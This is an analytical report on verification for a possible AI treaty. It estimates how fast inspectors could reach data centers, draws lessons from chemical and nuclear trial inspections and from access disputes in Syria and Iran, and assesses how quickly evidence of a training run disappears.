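Both treaties allow inspectors to charter a plane if scheduled flights are too slow. Each state supplies a standing diplomatic clearance number in advance, so the inspectorate doesn't have to negotiate permission for every flight. The two sides also agree on the air routes. Military aircraft still need separate permission under the test-ban treaty. The host must provide parking, fuel and security for the plane, and may not charge landing fees.

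The flight plan can give the inspection away, however. The inspectorate must send it at least six hours before the plane leaves the last airfield outside the host's airspace, and it must identify the plane as an inspection aircraft. The host's warning before landing is therefore at least

warning from the flight plan = 6 hours + duration of the last flight

The chemical treaty requires that the host be told which site is under suspicion only 12 hours before inspectors land. If their last flight takes nine hours, the host receives the flight plan six hours before takeoff, or 15 hours before landing. That is three hours before it must be told the site. An operator running a forbidden job might stop it before the site is named.

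Inspectors could reduce this warning by landing in a neighboring country first. A flight from Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia to Hohhot in Inner Mongolia takes roughly an hour and a half, so they could file the flight plan seven and a half hours before landing, well after the formal notice. Inspectors with valid visas could also take a scheduled flight without filing a flight plan, though the host might still recognize their names on the passenger list.

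### Equipment, transport and escorts

Under the chemical treaty, the parties approve a list of inspection equipment in advance. The OPCW attaches documents and identifying devices to each item, and the host may check the equipment at the point of entry and exclude anything that doesn't match its description. These checks must not make the team miss the treaty's deadlines, but Tucker estimated that they would take four to six hours, well within the 36-hour limit for reaching an undeclared site.

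Equipment for an AI inspection would be harder to clear. Inspectors might bring laptops, devices for reading storage drives and network recorders, and even an honest host would worry that one of them could copy model weights or infect the network. Checking a laptop against its description would not rule this out, so the host might reasonably want to examine the software, which could take days if nobody had done it beforehand.

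Both treaties let inspectors ask the host to lend them equipment. Borrowing it would avoid the border check, but inspectors would have to trust a computer supplied by the suspect. It might be better to keep approved equipment in the country in an enclosure sealed by both sides, much as the IAEA keeps its reference photographs at enrichment plants.

The accused state also arranges the team's transport, lodging, meals, interpreters and medical care, and the inspectorate reimburses it. Inspectors therefore depend on that state to reach the site. The treaties require it to do everything in its power to get them there safely, and its escorts must not delay their work.

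In the United States, several agencies have to coordinate. The OPCW notifies the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Washington, which passes the notice on. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency processes the team at the point of entry, handles its equipment and arranges transport. The Bureau of Industry and Security hosts and escorts the team if the suspected site is private. US law requires the US National Authority to authorize the inspection, according to GovInfo. It also requires an FBI agent to accompany each team visit, according to CustomsMobile's *Authority to conduct inspections*. Officials could do most of this while the inspectors are in the air, but every agency involved adds people who might warn the operator.

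### From The Hague to Inner Mongolia or Tennessee

Suppose an AI inspectorate in The Hague has to send a team to a large data center, either Huawei's at Horinger, near Hohhot, or SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Horinger is about 7,500 kilometers away and Memphis about 7,300, so at 850 kilometers per hour either flight would take about nine hours.

In the best case, the inspectors already have visas, the host has approved their equipment, and a chartered plane with a clearance number can land at Hohhot or Memphis. In the other case, the host has accepted the inspectors but made no other arrangements. It issues visas within the 48 hours the test-ban treaty allows, and the team packs while it waits. The team then takes scheduled flights with one change, and the host spends six hours checking the team's equipment. The times in the table are rough estimates, except for the treaty periods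 and the equipment check, which uses Tucker's estimate.

| Stage, in hours | Horinger, cleared | Colossus 2, cleared | Horinger, not cleared | Colossus 2, not cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for visas | 0 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Assembling the team | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Flight | 9 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Entry and equipment check | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Road | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **17** | **16.5** | **68** | **67.5** |

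The six hours for assembly come from the flight-plan rule, so a team that could pack in two hours would still have to wait another four. If the host took a month to issue visas, as the Additional Protocol allows, the team would need almost 31 days to reach Horinger.

The cleared times are best cases. If China had named Beijing as the nearest point of entry instead of Hohhot, the team would have to drive about 500 kilometers, and the total for Horinger would rise from 17 hours to about 22. Beijing would still satisfy the 12-hour rule for that site. Avoiding Russian airspace might add two hours to the flight.

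Fatigue from travel is another problem. Under an old United Nations travel rule, staff normally did not have to start work within 12 hours of arrival if the last stage of a long journey took more than six hours. If the team followed that rule, it would start work 27 hours after the decision to send it.

An uncooperative host could delay the team much longer without breaking the chemical treaty's rules. If the site were undeclared, the host could take the full 36 hours after the team landed to bring it to the perimeter, even though the drive from Hohhot takes an hour. The team would then arrive 51 hours after setting out to assemble.

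### What travel rules out

Under these rules, inspectors need at least about 16 hours to reach either site from The Hague. They could therefore meet the draft AI treaty's limit of 24 hours from the decision to inspect until access, but only with prior clearances. At Horinger, they would then have seven hours left for the briefing, any dispute over the boundary and any other delays. Without clearances, they would miss the deadline by almost two days.

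The operator's warning can be much shorter than the journey, though, if the inspectors leave before the host receives notice. If the treaty let them take a scheduled flight and name the site only on landing, the operator at Horinger would have about two hours' warning, as at an enrichment plant, even though the team had come from Europe. Both those two hours and the half-hour drive from the airport in Memphis would still give the operator far too much warning for inspectors to catch a training run in progress.

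Regional bases would shorten the journey considerably. The IAEA already has regional offices in Tokyo, about three hours' flight from Hohhot, and Toronto, about two hours from Memphis. The table compares these bases with The Hague, assuming every clearance is in place.

| Base and flight-plan rule | Hours to Horinger | Hours to Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, six hours before departure | 17 | 16.5 |
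| Tokyo or Toronto, six hours before departure | 11 | 9.5 |
| Tokyo or Toronto, one hour before departure | 6 | 4.5 |

Moving the team closer saves six or seven hours, and changing the flight-plan rule saves another five if the inspectors are packed and a crew is on standby. With a shorter last flight, the host would also no longer receive the flight plan before the chemical treaty's 12-hour notice. The bases would be expensive because each would need enough experts on call to send a full team. China might also object to a base in Japan.

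The hours saved would help most against an operator trying to truck chips away, because inspectors might arrive before the loading was finished. If the operator only had to stop a computing job, arriving a few hours sooner would make little difference.

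## What trial inspections showed about the timetables

Governments have rehearsed challenge inspections since the late 1980s. The trials showed that a well-prepared host could protect even nuclear weapons secrets, and that a small team could check a large depot in less than a day. They provide much less evidence about how a violator would use the notice period, because the best-documented trials took place at prepared sites where the hosts had no apparent violation to hide.

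### Trials during the treaty negotiations

Britain was the first country to try out challenge inspections, according to a defence minister's written answer in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. The Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office ran six trial inspections at government sites over two years. They wanted to find out whether Britain could demonstrate compliance without revealing legitimate secrets, and to take any lessons to the treaty negotiations in Geneva.

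Other countries soon followed. The Conference on Disarmament's list of documents for 1990 includes a Soviet report on a trial at a military facility. France inspected one of its own army ammunition depots on 6 and 7 June that year, according to a chronology printed with Cooper (1990), in *Inspections on Request*. France described the depot as "not particularly sensitive" and concluded that more trials were necessary. In August the United States and the Soviet Union reached preliminary agreement on two joint trials. Britain and Germany reported on two joint trials in 1991, and Britain also reported on trials at civil chemical plants, according to CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*.

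### Letting inspectors choose where to look

Disputes over access had made inspectors suspicious in the early British trials, so the organizers came up with "random selective access" to avoid them. According to Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, the host limits how much inspectors may see but lets them choose which parts.

In a trial inspection at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the host offered to open 20 percent of the bunkers in a highly secured area, and the inspectors picked which ones. The inspectors then waited while staff covered sensitive features inside, and checks on people entering and leaving the bunkers made sure nobody removed anything. Some of the chosen bunkers did contain nuclear weapons. The inspectors did not yet have portable instruments that could show the weapons' payloads were not chemical.

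Another trial took place at a site that designed and produced components for nuclear weapons. The host divided an especially sensitive building into about 40 zones and let the inspectors enter up to 20 percent of them, or about eight. In each zone, staff covered only equipment too small to contain anything relevant to the chemical treaty. In some very sensitive zones, the inspectors chose again among sub-zones. Cooper reports that the inspectors could not work out the building's purpose or the amounts of material in it, even though one of them was a nuclear scientist.

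This method reduces the work a host has to do before inspectors arrive. Staff only need to cover the equipment in the zones that the inspectors pick, and they can do it while the inspectors wait. Most of the preparation is planning, which a site can do years in advance. Cooper recommends that each sensitive site decide beforehand what it must always hide, start with a more restrictive offer, and give way in steps if the inspectors aren't satisfied. He doesn't say how long the planning or the covering took, so we can't tell from the British trials how much notice an unprepared site would need.

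Cooper also writes that the free choice of zones ruled out chemical weapons in any of them "to all intents and purposes". This is too strong if a violator needs only a little space. If inspectors choose n of N zones at random and k zones contain evidence, the chance that they enter at least one of those k zones is

chance = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The table gives the results for a choice of eight zones out of 40.

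| Zones containing evidence | Chance of entering at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |

A violator who keeps everything in one zone would therefore escape detection four times out of five. Inspectors can improve their odds by choosing the zones that look most suspicious, but only after they have seen some of the building.

Tucker's experts ran into this problem in their fictional D.I.R.E. case. The host let the inspectors choose five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory by number, and all five were empty and dimly lit. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area, but the host refused access because the inspectors hadn't picked it. Several experts thought the team should have walked through the building with the doors open before choosing. In their view, random choice works best for buildings that look alike and serve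 the same purpose, such as storage bunkers.

Rows of identical server racks would fit that description well. A large training run uses many chips, so even a small random sample would probably include some of them. But the sample would help only if the chips kept records of past jobs.

### Six hours at an ammunition depot

West Germany held a trial inspection in August 1989 at an air force ammunition depot of about 150 hectares, with some 35 ammunition stores and service buildings. According to the Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990), the team had five members: two chemical weapons specialists, an expert on how depots are organized and two safety experts. They ended the inspection after about six hours, compared with the 84 the treaty now allows, because they didn't expect to learn anything else significant.

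The inspectors could work so quickly because they spent little time on the ammunition. After a briefing and a bus tour, they walked around the administrative area and looked at the medical station, workshops, stores and scrapyard. They were looking for signs that people at the depot handled poison gas, such as protective clothing, special treatment of liquid waste, decontamination equipment or stunted plants. This gave them an "unexpectedly clear" first impression before they had opened any bunkers. They then examined the repair unit, the goods unit and only two ammunition stores. Some of the ammunition was in sealed containers, which they left closed.

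The host kept its secrets without much trouble. The escort refused to answer questions about manpower and guards, saying they were unrelated to chemical weapons. West Germany concluded that inspectors could dispel a suspicion with sufficient certainty without seeing sensitive information.

However, the trial was a poor test of short notice. The depot learned of the inspection a few days ahead, which is closer to the longest wait at an undeclared chemical site than to the minimum notice. The trial suggests that five days is enough to prepare a depot, but it can't show whether one day would have been enough.

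The team leader also asked the depot to close every exit except the main entrance. The Federal Republic of Germany warned that in a real inspection, closing and watching the exits would take considerable time and staff, especially at a large site. It recommended that inspectors bring their own support staff for this.

West Germany also recommended that hosts hand over operating data, including water and energy consumption, and this recommendation would apply to data centers too. If the operator hasn't altered them, such records are useful because they cover the time before the accusation.

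### Larger teams and less helpful hosts

By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had run trial challenge inspections, some of them with OPCW representatives. According to Tucker, the teams all had only about ten members, although a major military or industrial site could need many more. Watching the two busy gates in the D.I.R.E. case would take 12 inspectors, more than an entire trial team.

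A large team also takes longer to arrive. In the D.I.R.E. case, the OPCW wanted to send 30 inspectors and six tonnes of equipment, but no charter plane was available and each of the two airlines had only ten free seats per flight. The team took four flights, and the last inspectors landed almost 26 hours after the first.

The OPCW's own exercises since 1997 had ranged from simple call-outs of staff to full-scale trials, according to its *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). The OPCW was confident that it could send a team at short notice, but it was still working on how to move large teams quickly with heavy equipment, some of which counts as dangerous goods. It also reported that states differed considerably in whether they had issued the required two-year visas and kept flight clearance numbers valid. An exercise with a willing host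 could easily miss such gaps, because the host would sort out the paperwork beforehand.

The trials showed some ways inspectors lose time after they arrive. In a mock inspection in Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three quarters of what they heard. Briefings by the host generally lasted about three hours but varied greatly in quality. Tucker reports that some of the worst were in trials at American military sites, where hosts tended to make them as uninformative as possible. Setting up the team's chemical laboratory takes another four to six hours.

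Too much restriction can also backfire on the host. In one British trial, the person playing the accuser's observer had a list of secrets to find out, so the host confined the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and accused the host of concealing essential information. In other British trials, inspectors became suspicious because the host was so helpful that they felt it was leading them.

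### Launching a test-ban inspection

The CTBTO has held two large field exercises, in Kazakhstan in 2008 and in Jordan in 2014. Before the Jordan exercise, it rehearsed the phases of an inspection separately. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* (Sweeney 2013) summarizes what participants learned from the first rehearsal.

In the launch rehearsal in April 2012, staff selected a team, drew up an initial inspection plan, and packed and certified equipment. But it was mostly a headquarters exercise. The organizers simulated the Executive Council's decisions and sped up parts of the timetable. To save money, they also limited the call-up and travel of outside participants. The exercise therefore tested whether staff knew what to do more than how long it would take to get a team on a plane.

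A second rehearsal, in September, covered arrival and the end of an inspection. More than 90 people took part over seven working days. They moved 65 tonnes of equipment, put up 17 tents and practiced the checks at the point of entry, with strong support from the Austrian military. Participants found that logistics and planning had improved considerably since Kazakhstan, but thought that health and safety and the checking of equipment at the base of operations needed more attention.

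The organizers didn't plan to act out the full launch phase in Jordan either. These exercises therefore don't show whether a team could reach the point of entry within six days of a request, as the test-ban treaty requires. An AI inspectorate could probably ship its equipment more easily, since its inspectors would need computers and recording devices rather than tonnes of field equipment. It would still have to find out how quickly it could call up its experts.

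According to Open Nuclear Network (2024), the CTBTO had exercised on-site inspections and planned to do so again in 2025, but the test-ban treaty's procedure for consultation and clarification before an inspection had been comparatively neglected. That procedure can give the accused state more warning, because asking for an explanation reveals the accuser's suspicion before it requests an inspection.

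### Rehearsals with nothing to find

West Germany wanted to learn what it would take to reveal a violation, but nothing in its report suggests that anyone had hidden one at the depot. The inspectors showed only that they could clear a compliant site in six hours. They might also have cleared a site with a violation, since a team that looks inside two ammunition stores could easily miss a few gas shells in a third.

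The national trials didn't fully test secrecy either. The hosts and inspectors presumably worked for the same government, so a leak would have done little damage. An American host facing Chinese inspectors would probably cover more and argue longer.

Real hosts can be much less helpful than volunteers, even when they have accepted the inspection. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* describes some of the first routine chemical inspections in the United States, in 1997. One team brought the wrong electrical adapter, and American officials refused to lend them one or let them buy one at a nearby store because it wouldn't be officially approved equipment. Officials also turned back equipment at the point of entry because the tape sealing it had a different name on the approved list. The United States already had years of experience with arms control inspections, and it later became more cooperative.

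Organizers can ask a host to be difficult, as they seem to have done in the OPCW's 2011 exercise. But a host who is only acting guilty has no real evidence to destroy, so such an exercise can't measure how much evidence would be left when inspectors got in.

The delays in these trials are therefore best read as minimums. If a cooperative host takes three hours over a briefing, an unwilling one is unlikely to be quicker. The results on managed access show what a host can do when it has planned ahead and knows inspectors are coming.

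### Hiding a real training run

A mock inspection of a data center could include a planted violation, such as a training run forbidden only under the rules of the exercise. Such a run would be harmless, unlike nerve agent planted at a chemical plant. One team could start the run on a test cluster and try to hide it as soon as notice of the inspection arrived. Inspectors would then look for a run without knowing whether there was one. Some trials should have no run, so that the organizers could also count false alarms.

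Repeating the exercise with no notice, two hours, 24 hours and five days would show how quickly the chance of detection falls as notice gets longer. Each notice period would need a fair number of trials, because even if inspectors found the run in all ten, the true detection rate could be as low as 74 percent at the 95 percent confidence level (0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.05). Thirty successes in a row would raise that lower limit to about 90 percent.

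Such an experiment would probably still overstate how well inspectors could detect a real violation. The team hiding the run would have days or weeks to prepare, while a government planning a violation could spend months rehearsing the cleanup.

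## How long access took in real cases

Under the treaties, inspectors should get access within hours, days or at most a few weeks. In the disputed cases on record they have waited for months, and in Iran they were still waiting in November 2026.

| Place | Notice or planned wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Barzah research center, Syria, 2017 | 10 days | 37 days |
| Two undeclared locations in Iran, 2020 | 24 hours at least | About seven months for the first |
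| Enrichment plant at Isfahan, Iran, 2025 | One day | More than 17 months, with no visit yet |
| Undamaged facilities at Isfahan, Iran, 2025 | 14 days | At least two months |

### Two timetables that nobody has used

None of these cases was a challenge inspection, because no state had ever requested one as of the OPCW's 2025 update. States cannot request an inspection under the test-ban treaty until it enters into force.

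Barzah is the clearest example of a site where states had suspicions serious enough to justify a request for a challenge inspection. In November 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council ordered inspections there twice a year, with access to every building and room. According to Greengarden, Syria learned on 19 January 2017 that inspectors would come on 29 January. Two days before the team planned to leave, Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds. The inspectors got in on 25 February but did not see every area.

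Syria was in a civil war, so the security concerns may have been genuine. But Greengarden points out that the delay also gave the government time to move or hide any chlorine cylinders. Samples from two inspections contained no scheduled chemicals, the substances that the treaty lists by name. Chlorine, which has many lawful uses, is not on those lists.

In April 2018 the United States, France and Britain bombed Barzah. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

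### Short notice as a routine

The IAEA, by contrast, has used complementary access regularly. Iran accounted for 33 of the 45 such visits in countries where the agency had not yet concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. These figures come from an Iranian note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 8 June 2020 received from the Permanent Mission* (2020). The note dates the visits to 2018, but Iran's Permanent Mission told the agency's Board that they took place in 2019, which is more likely because the note cites the agency's statistics for that year.

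Thirty-three visits a year is about one every 11 days. Iran also received 432 inspections in 2019, and almost seven inspectors were in the country on a typical day. A host with that much practice has escorts, keys and procedures ready, which is probably a large part of why short notice works.

Iran wrote in a note that the agency had visited every location it needed to, often at short notice. The note was a reply to criticism over two places Iran was unwilling to open, and its figures mostly describe places Iran was willing to open. The figures also don't separate visits at 24 hours' notice from visits at two hours' notice, or show how many visits started late.

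### Seven months for two locations

In July and August 2019 the IAEA asked Iran about three places that it had never declared. The agency described them in *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020):

- At the first, Iran may have drilled and chemically treated a disc of uranium metal in 2002 or 2003. The site underwent such thorough cleaning and leveling in 2003 and 2004 that the agency saw no point in visiting it.
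- At the second, Iran may have processed uranium ore in 2003. Most of the buildings disappeared in 2004.
- At the third, Iran may have stored nuclear material and tested conventional explosives outdoors in 2003. From July 2019 the agency observed what looked like an effort to clean up part of the site.

The cleanup at the third location began in the same month as the agency's questions, half a year before formal notice. This doesn't prove that the questions prompted the cleanup, but it suggests how much warning a host can get before anyone requests access.

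The IAEA requested access to the second and third places on 26 and 27 January 2020, to take environmental samples. Iran refused on 27 January, and talks in Vienna and Tehran over the next four months did not change its position. On 19 June the agency's Board of Governors voted 25 to 2, with 7 abstentions, to call on Iran to cooperate, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Iran agreed to both visits on 26 August, after the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, met the Iranian president in Tehran.

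Inspectors had taken samples at one of the sites by 4 September (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Report Notes Progress on Investigation*). In September, Grossi told the Board that the second visit would take place by the end of the month (IAEA statement). The 24-day procedure in the Iran nuclear deal would have ended by 20 February, but the agency had made its requests under the Additional Protocol and stressed that they were unrelated to the deal.

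Iran gave three main reasons for refusing. It argued that the Board had closed the investigation of its past nuclear work in December 2015. It said that the requests rested on documents that intelligence services had fabricated, and that allegations from a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no legal standing. It also feared having to answer thousands of pages of accusations in an endless process. In June 2020 it objected to the word "denial" because it was still willing to discuss what it called a non-urgent issue.

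The agency replied that there was no legal ambiguity, and the protocol's text seems to support this. It requires the agency to give reasons for a visit but does not say that they must come from public sources. Iran correctly pointed out that the agency's glossary doesn't count secret intelligence as "open source" information, but that doesn't mean the agency may use only open sources. Iran's worry about forged documents is more reasonable, although a visit would have been a good way to test them.

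An accusation about a secret training run would probably also rest on intelligence. An AI treaty should therefore specify what an accuser has to show, or the first inspection could begin with the same argument.

Despite the wait, the IAEA reported in 2021 that samples from both places contained uranium particles produced by human activity. One of the places was Varamin, where the suspected ore processing had occurred 17 years earlier. In its May 2025 assessment, also titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the agency still had no credible explanation for undeclared nuclear material and activities at Varamin and two other locations. It judged that all three had belonged to an undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* concluded that Iran had clearly violated its obligations,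 but that the agency had found no evidence of a current secret program.

### From routine visits to war

Iran had never ratified the Additional Protocol, but applied it voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006 and provisionally from January 2016 until 23 February 2021. The IAEA carried out 33 complementary accesses there in one earlier year and has carried out none since Iran stopped applying the protocol. It also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges. Inspections of declared facilities continued under the basic safeguards agreement.

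On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency asked to see it immediately, Iran agreed, and inspectors planned to go the next day, which would have been the quickest access of the whole period. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the agency canceled the visit. The United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

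Inspectors regained access to undamaged facilities slowly. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July, but inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Over the next two days, the agency notified Iran of visits to facilities in Tehran and Isfahan. According to the agency's November 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, Iran at first opened only the Tehran research reactor, despite 14 days' notice. Inspectors had reached three more facilities in Tehran by 12 November and were only then on their way to Isfahan, two months after the notice.

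Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against the country, but inspectors continued to visit undamaged facilities. By late February 2026 they had been to 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The thirteenth was a power plant in the early stages of construction, with no nuclear material. Iran still hadn't let inspectors into any of the eight bombed facilities or the new plant at Isfahan.

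The biggest worry was Iran's highly enriched uranium. Before the attacks, Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, and Grossi has estimated that this could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month. In February 2026, the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had kept some of the uranium. The images, like a vehicle log at a chemical plant, couldn't show what was in the vehicles.

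### The 2026 war and the November Board meeting

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA again stopped its inspections. Its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), lists damage to entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant and to a structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor. A plant that made heavy water, which some reactors use, suffered severe damage.

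Since then inspectors have visited only Bushehr, at the start of June and in mid-September. Bushehr's reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, so these visits provided no information about the material that worried the agency. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes Bushehr as the only facility inspected "since last June". That phrase can't mean June 2025, because inspectors visited nine facilities elsewhere in Iran between then and February 2026.

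An interim peace accord between the United States and Iran did not reopen the other sites. Grossi said in late June that complying with the accord would require giving inspectors access, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. Iran had indicated that it would keep key sites closed until it had a final deal and sanctions relief.

In September the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that many saw the referral as largely symbolic because China and Russia could veto sanctions.

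Before the Board's November meeting, the agency suggested "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency also told member states that it did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether the plant contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

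At the meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* reports that they cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from the bombed sites. Iran answered that American and Israeli attacks, and the threat of more, had made normal inspections impossible. It said it had no guarantee that the United States, as a Board member, would not use inspectors' findings to choose new targets. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Iran's ambassador said holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect.

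The fear of new attacks is plausible, particularly for a plant whose location is still secret. It is less convincing for the bombed sites, since the attackers already know where they are, although inspectors could still reveal what had survived. To accommodate Iran's concerns, the agency offered in February to start by examining the Isfahan plant's design elsewhere, such as at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization. But it insisted that Iran was legally obliged to cooperate even if it still felt threatened.

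Iran's behavior suggests that danger was not the only consideration. It admitted inspectors to undamaged facilities for months after the first attacks, while keeping the bombed ones closed. It could decide access site by site, and it withheld the most sensitive sites.

### Why shorter notice would not have helped

A shorter notice period would have made no difference in any of the Iranian disputes. In January 2020 Iran refused access within a day, and inspectors got in only after a political agreement seven months later. In June 2025 Iran accepted one day's notice for a visit to its new plant, but a war prevented the visit.

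Iran is an extreme case, since few governments come under air attack during a dispute over inspections. The routine visits may understate typical delays, because a host with nothing to hide at a site has little reason to delay. Together, the cases still suggest that a short notice period works when the host is used to inspections and willing to allow them. When the host is unwilling, the wait depends on what it expects to gain or lose by refusing.

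For an AI treaty between the United States and China, the Security Council would be even less useful than it has been with Iran. Both countries have a veto, so either could refuse an inspection without fear of UN sanctions. The treaty would need consequences that didn't depend on a Council vote. For example, it might release the other side from the treaty's limits if inspectors had not been let in after a fixed number of days.

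Without such a rule, an operator accused of a forbidden training run might continue it rather than stop and hide the evidence. Delaying access for as long as Iran did in 2020 could give the operator enough time to finish the model.

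## How long evidence lasts in a data center

Some evidence in a data center lasts for seconds and some for decades. An operator can stop a training job in seconds but would need days or weeks to remove thousands of chips. The operator has no control over records that utilities, chip sellers and satellite companies already hold.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long it takes to clear evidence out of a data center. The lifetimes in the table come from simple calculations and from measurements that engineers made for other reasons, mostly to keep training runs going.

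| Evidence | Lifetime once the operator starts to remove it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A running job | Seconds to minutes | Measured |
| Data in chip memory | Seconds to minutes without power | Measured on similar memory |
| Checkpoints, weights and logs on the site's disks | Minutes to hours | Published practice and calculation |
| Network cables | Hours to days | Calculated |
| Thousands of chips in racks | Days to weeks | Calculated |
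| Buildings and power lines | Months to years | Rough estimate |
| Records held by others | Months to decades | Depends on the holder |

### A running job

Large training runs stop and restart so often that operators have automated the process. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained a Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, most of them caused by hardware faults. Staff had to do significant manual work only three times, and the run spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

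Bigger clusters fail more often, because a fault in one chip can halt the whole job. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs (*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026). The table compares this with the training runs for Llama 3 and for Beam, a model with about 500 billion parameters from the company Reflection (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). It also includes a run on the 504-chip cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026).

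| Chips | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|
| 504 | 56 hours |
| 6,144 (Beam) | 4.7 hours |
| About 16,000 (Llama 3) | 2.8 hours |
| 100,000 (estimate) | 18 minutes |

The four sources count interruptions slightly differently, but the trend is clear. At 100,000 chips, six or seven ordinary failures would occur on average during a two-hour notice period, so inspectors couldn't treat a job that stopped in that time as a sign of guilt.

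Restarting is also quick. Beam's median time from a failure to the next training step was 9.7 minutes. The chips then took a while to return to full speed, so a typical restart lost about an hour. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) had put the time to stop, diagnose a fault and resume at several hours or even days in some cases. Reflection also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the Beam run's 21.9 days. An operator who switched to lawful work during an inspection would be doing much the same thing.

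The notice cloud companies give before taking back spare capacity is another measure of how much warning a job needs. They sell this capacity cheaply on the condition that they can reclaim it at any time. Amazon gives customers two minutes' warning, according to AWS's *Spot Instance interruption notices*, and Google gives up to 30 seconds, according to *Kubernetes spot and preemptible instances*. People still train models on these machines. *GoCkpt* (2025) cites a cluster of 64 of them that had 127 training failures in 24 hours, or about one every 11 minutes.

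An operator who stopped a job without saving it first would lose only the work since the last checkpoint. Large runs typically save one every 30 minutes, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). On the 504-chip cluster, 23 failed runs lost an average of about an hour of work each. For a violator, that is a small loss in a run that lasts weeks.

*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that large clusters can cut their power draw by 80 to 95 percent in a fraction of a second. Even inspectors already at the gate when the operator got the first warning would probably be too late to see the job running.

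### Data in chip memory

While a job runs, the model weights are in the chips' memory. AI chips use a stacked form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which stores data as electric charge that slowly leaks away. The hardware normally restores the charge every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Without power, the data fade over several seconds to minutes, according to *CODIC* (2021).

*Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (2024) measured how long data lasts in the memory of rented computing boards once the memory is no longer refreshed. After four minutes, between 30 and 50 percent of the 32-bit words were unchanged. After 18 minutes, 86 percent of the bits were still correct, but if the errors were spread evenly, fewer than one word in a hundred would be fully intact (0.86^32 is about 0.008). Inspectors couldn't restore a model from such data, though they might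 be able to tell whether it resembled a model they already had.

Memory chips keep their data much longer when cold. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) cites an experiment in which a chip cooled to −50 °C kept 99.9 percent of its data for minutes. AI chips run hot, so their memory may well lose data faster than these tests suggest.

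If the power stays on, data can remain in memory until something overwrites them. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2016) describes recovering data from graphics chips after programs such as Google Chrome and Adobe Reader had closed. Newer systems may clear the memory, and even if they don't, the next job will probably reuse it.

If any data in memory survived, a small part of a cluster could reveal a lot. Nvidia's GB300 chip has about 298 gigabytes of memory, according to *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), so seven chips could hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model. But data in memory lasts only slightly longer than the job itself, so inspectors would have to reach the right chips within minutes.

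### Checkpoints, logs and weights

Operators routinely delete most checkpoints because they take up a lot of space. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends saving one every five to ten minutes and automatically deleting all but the last three. On that schedule, each checkpoint lasts 15 to 30 minutes. Inspectors who found no old checkpoints therefore couldn't tell whether the operator had deleted them to hide something.

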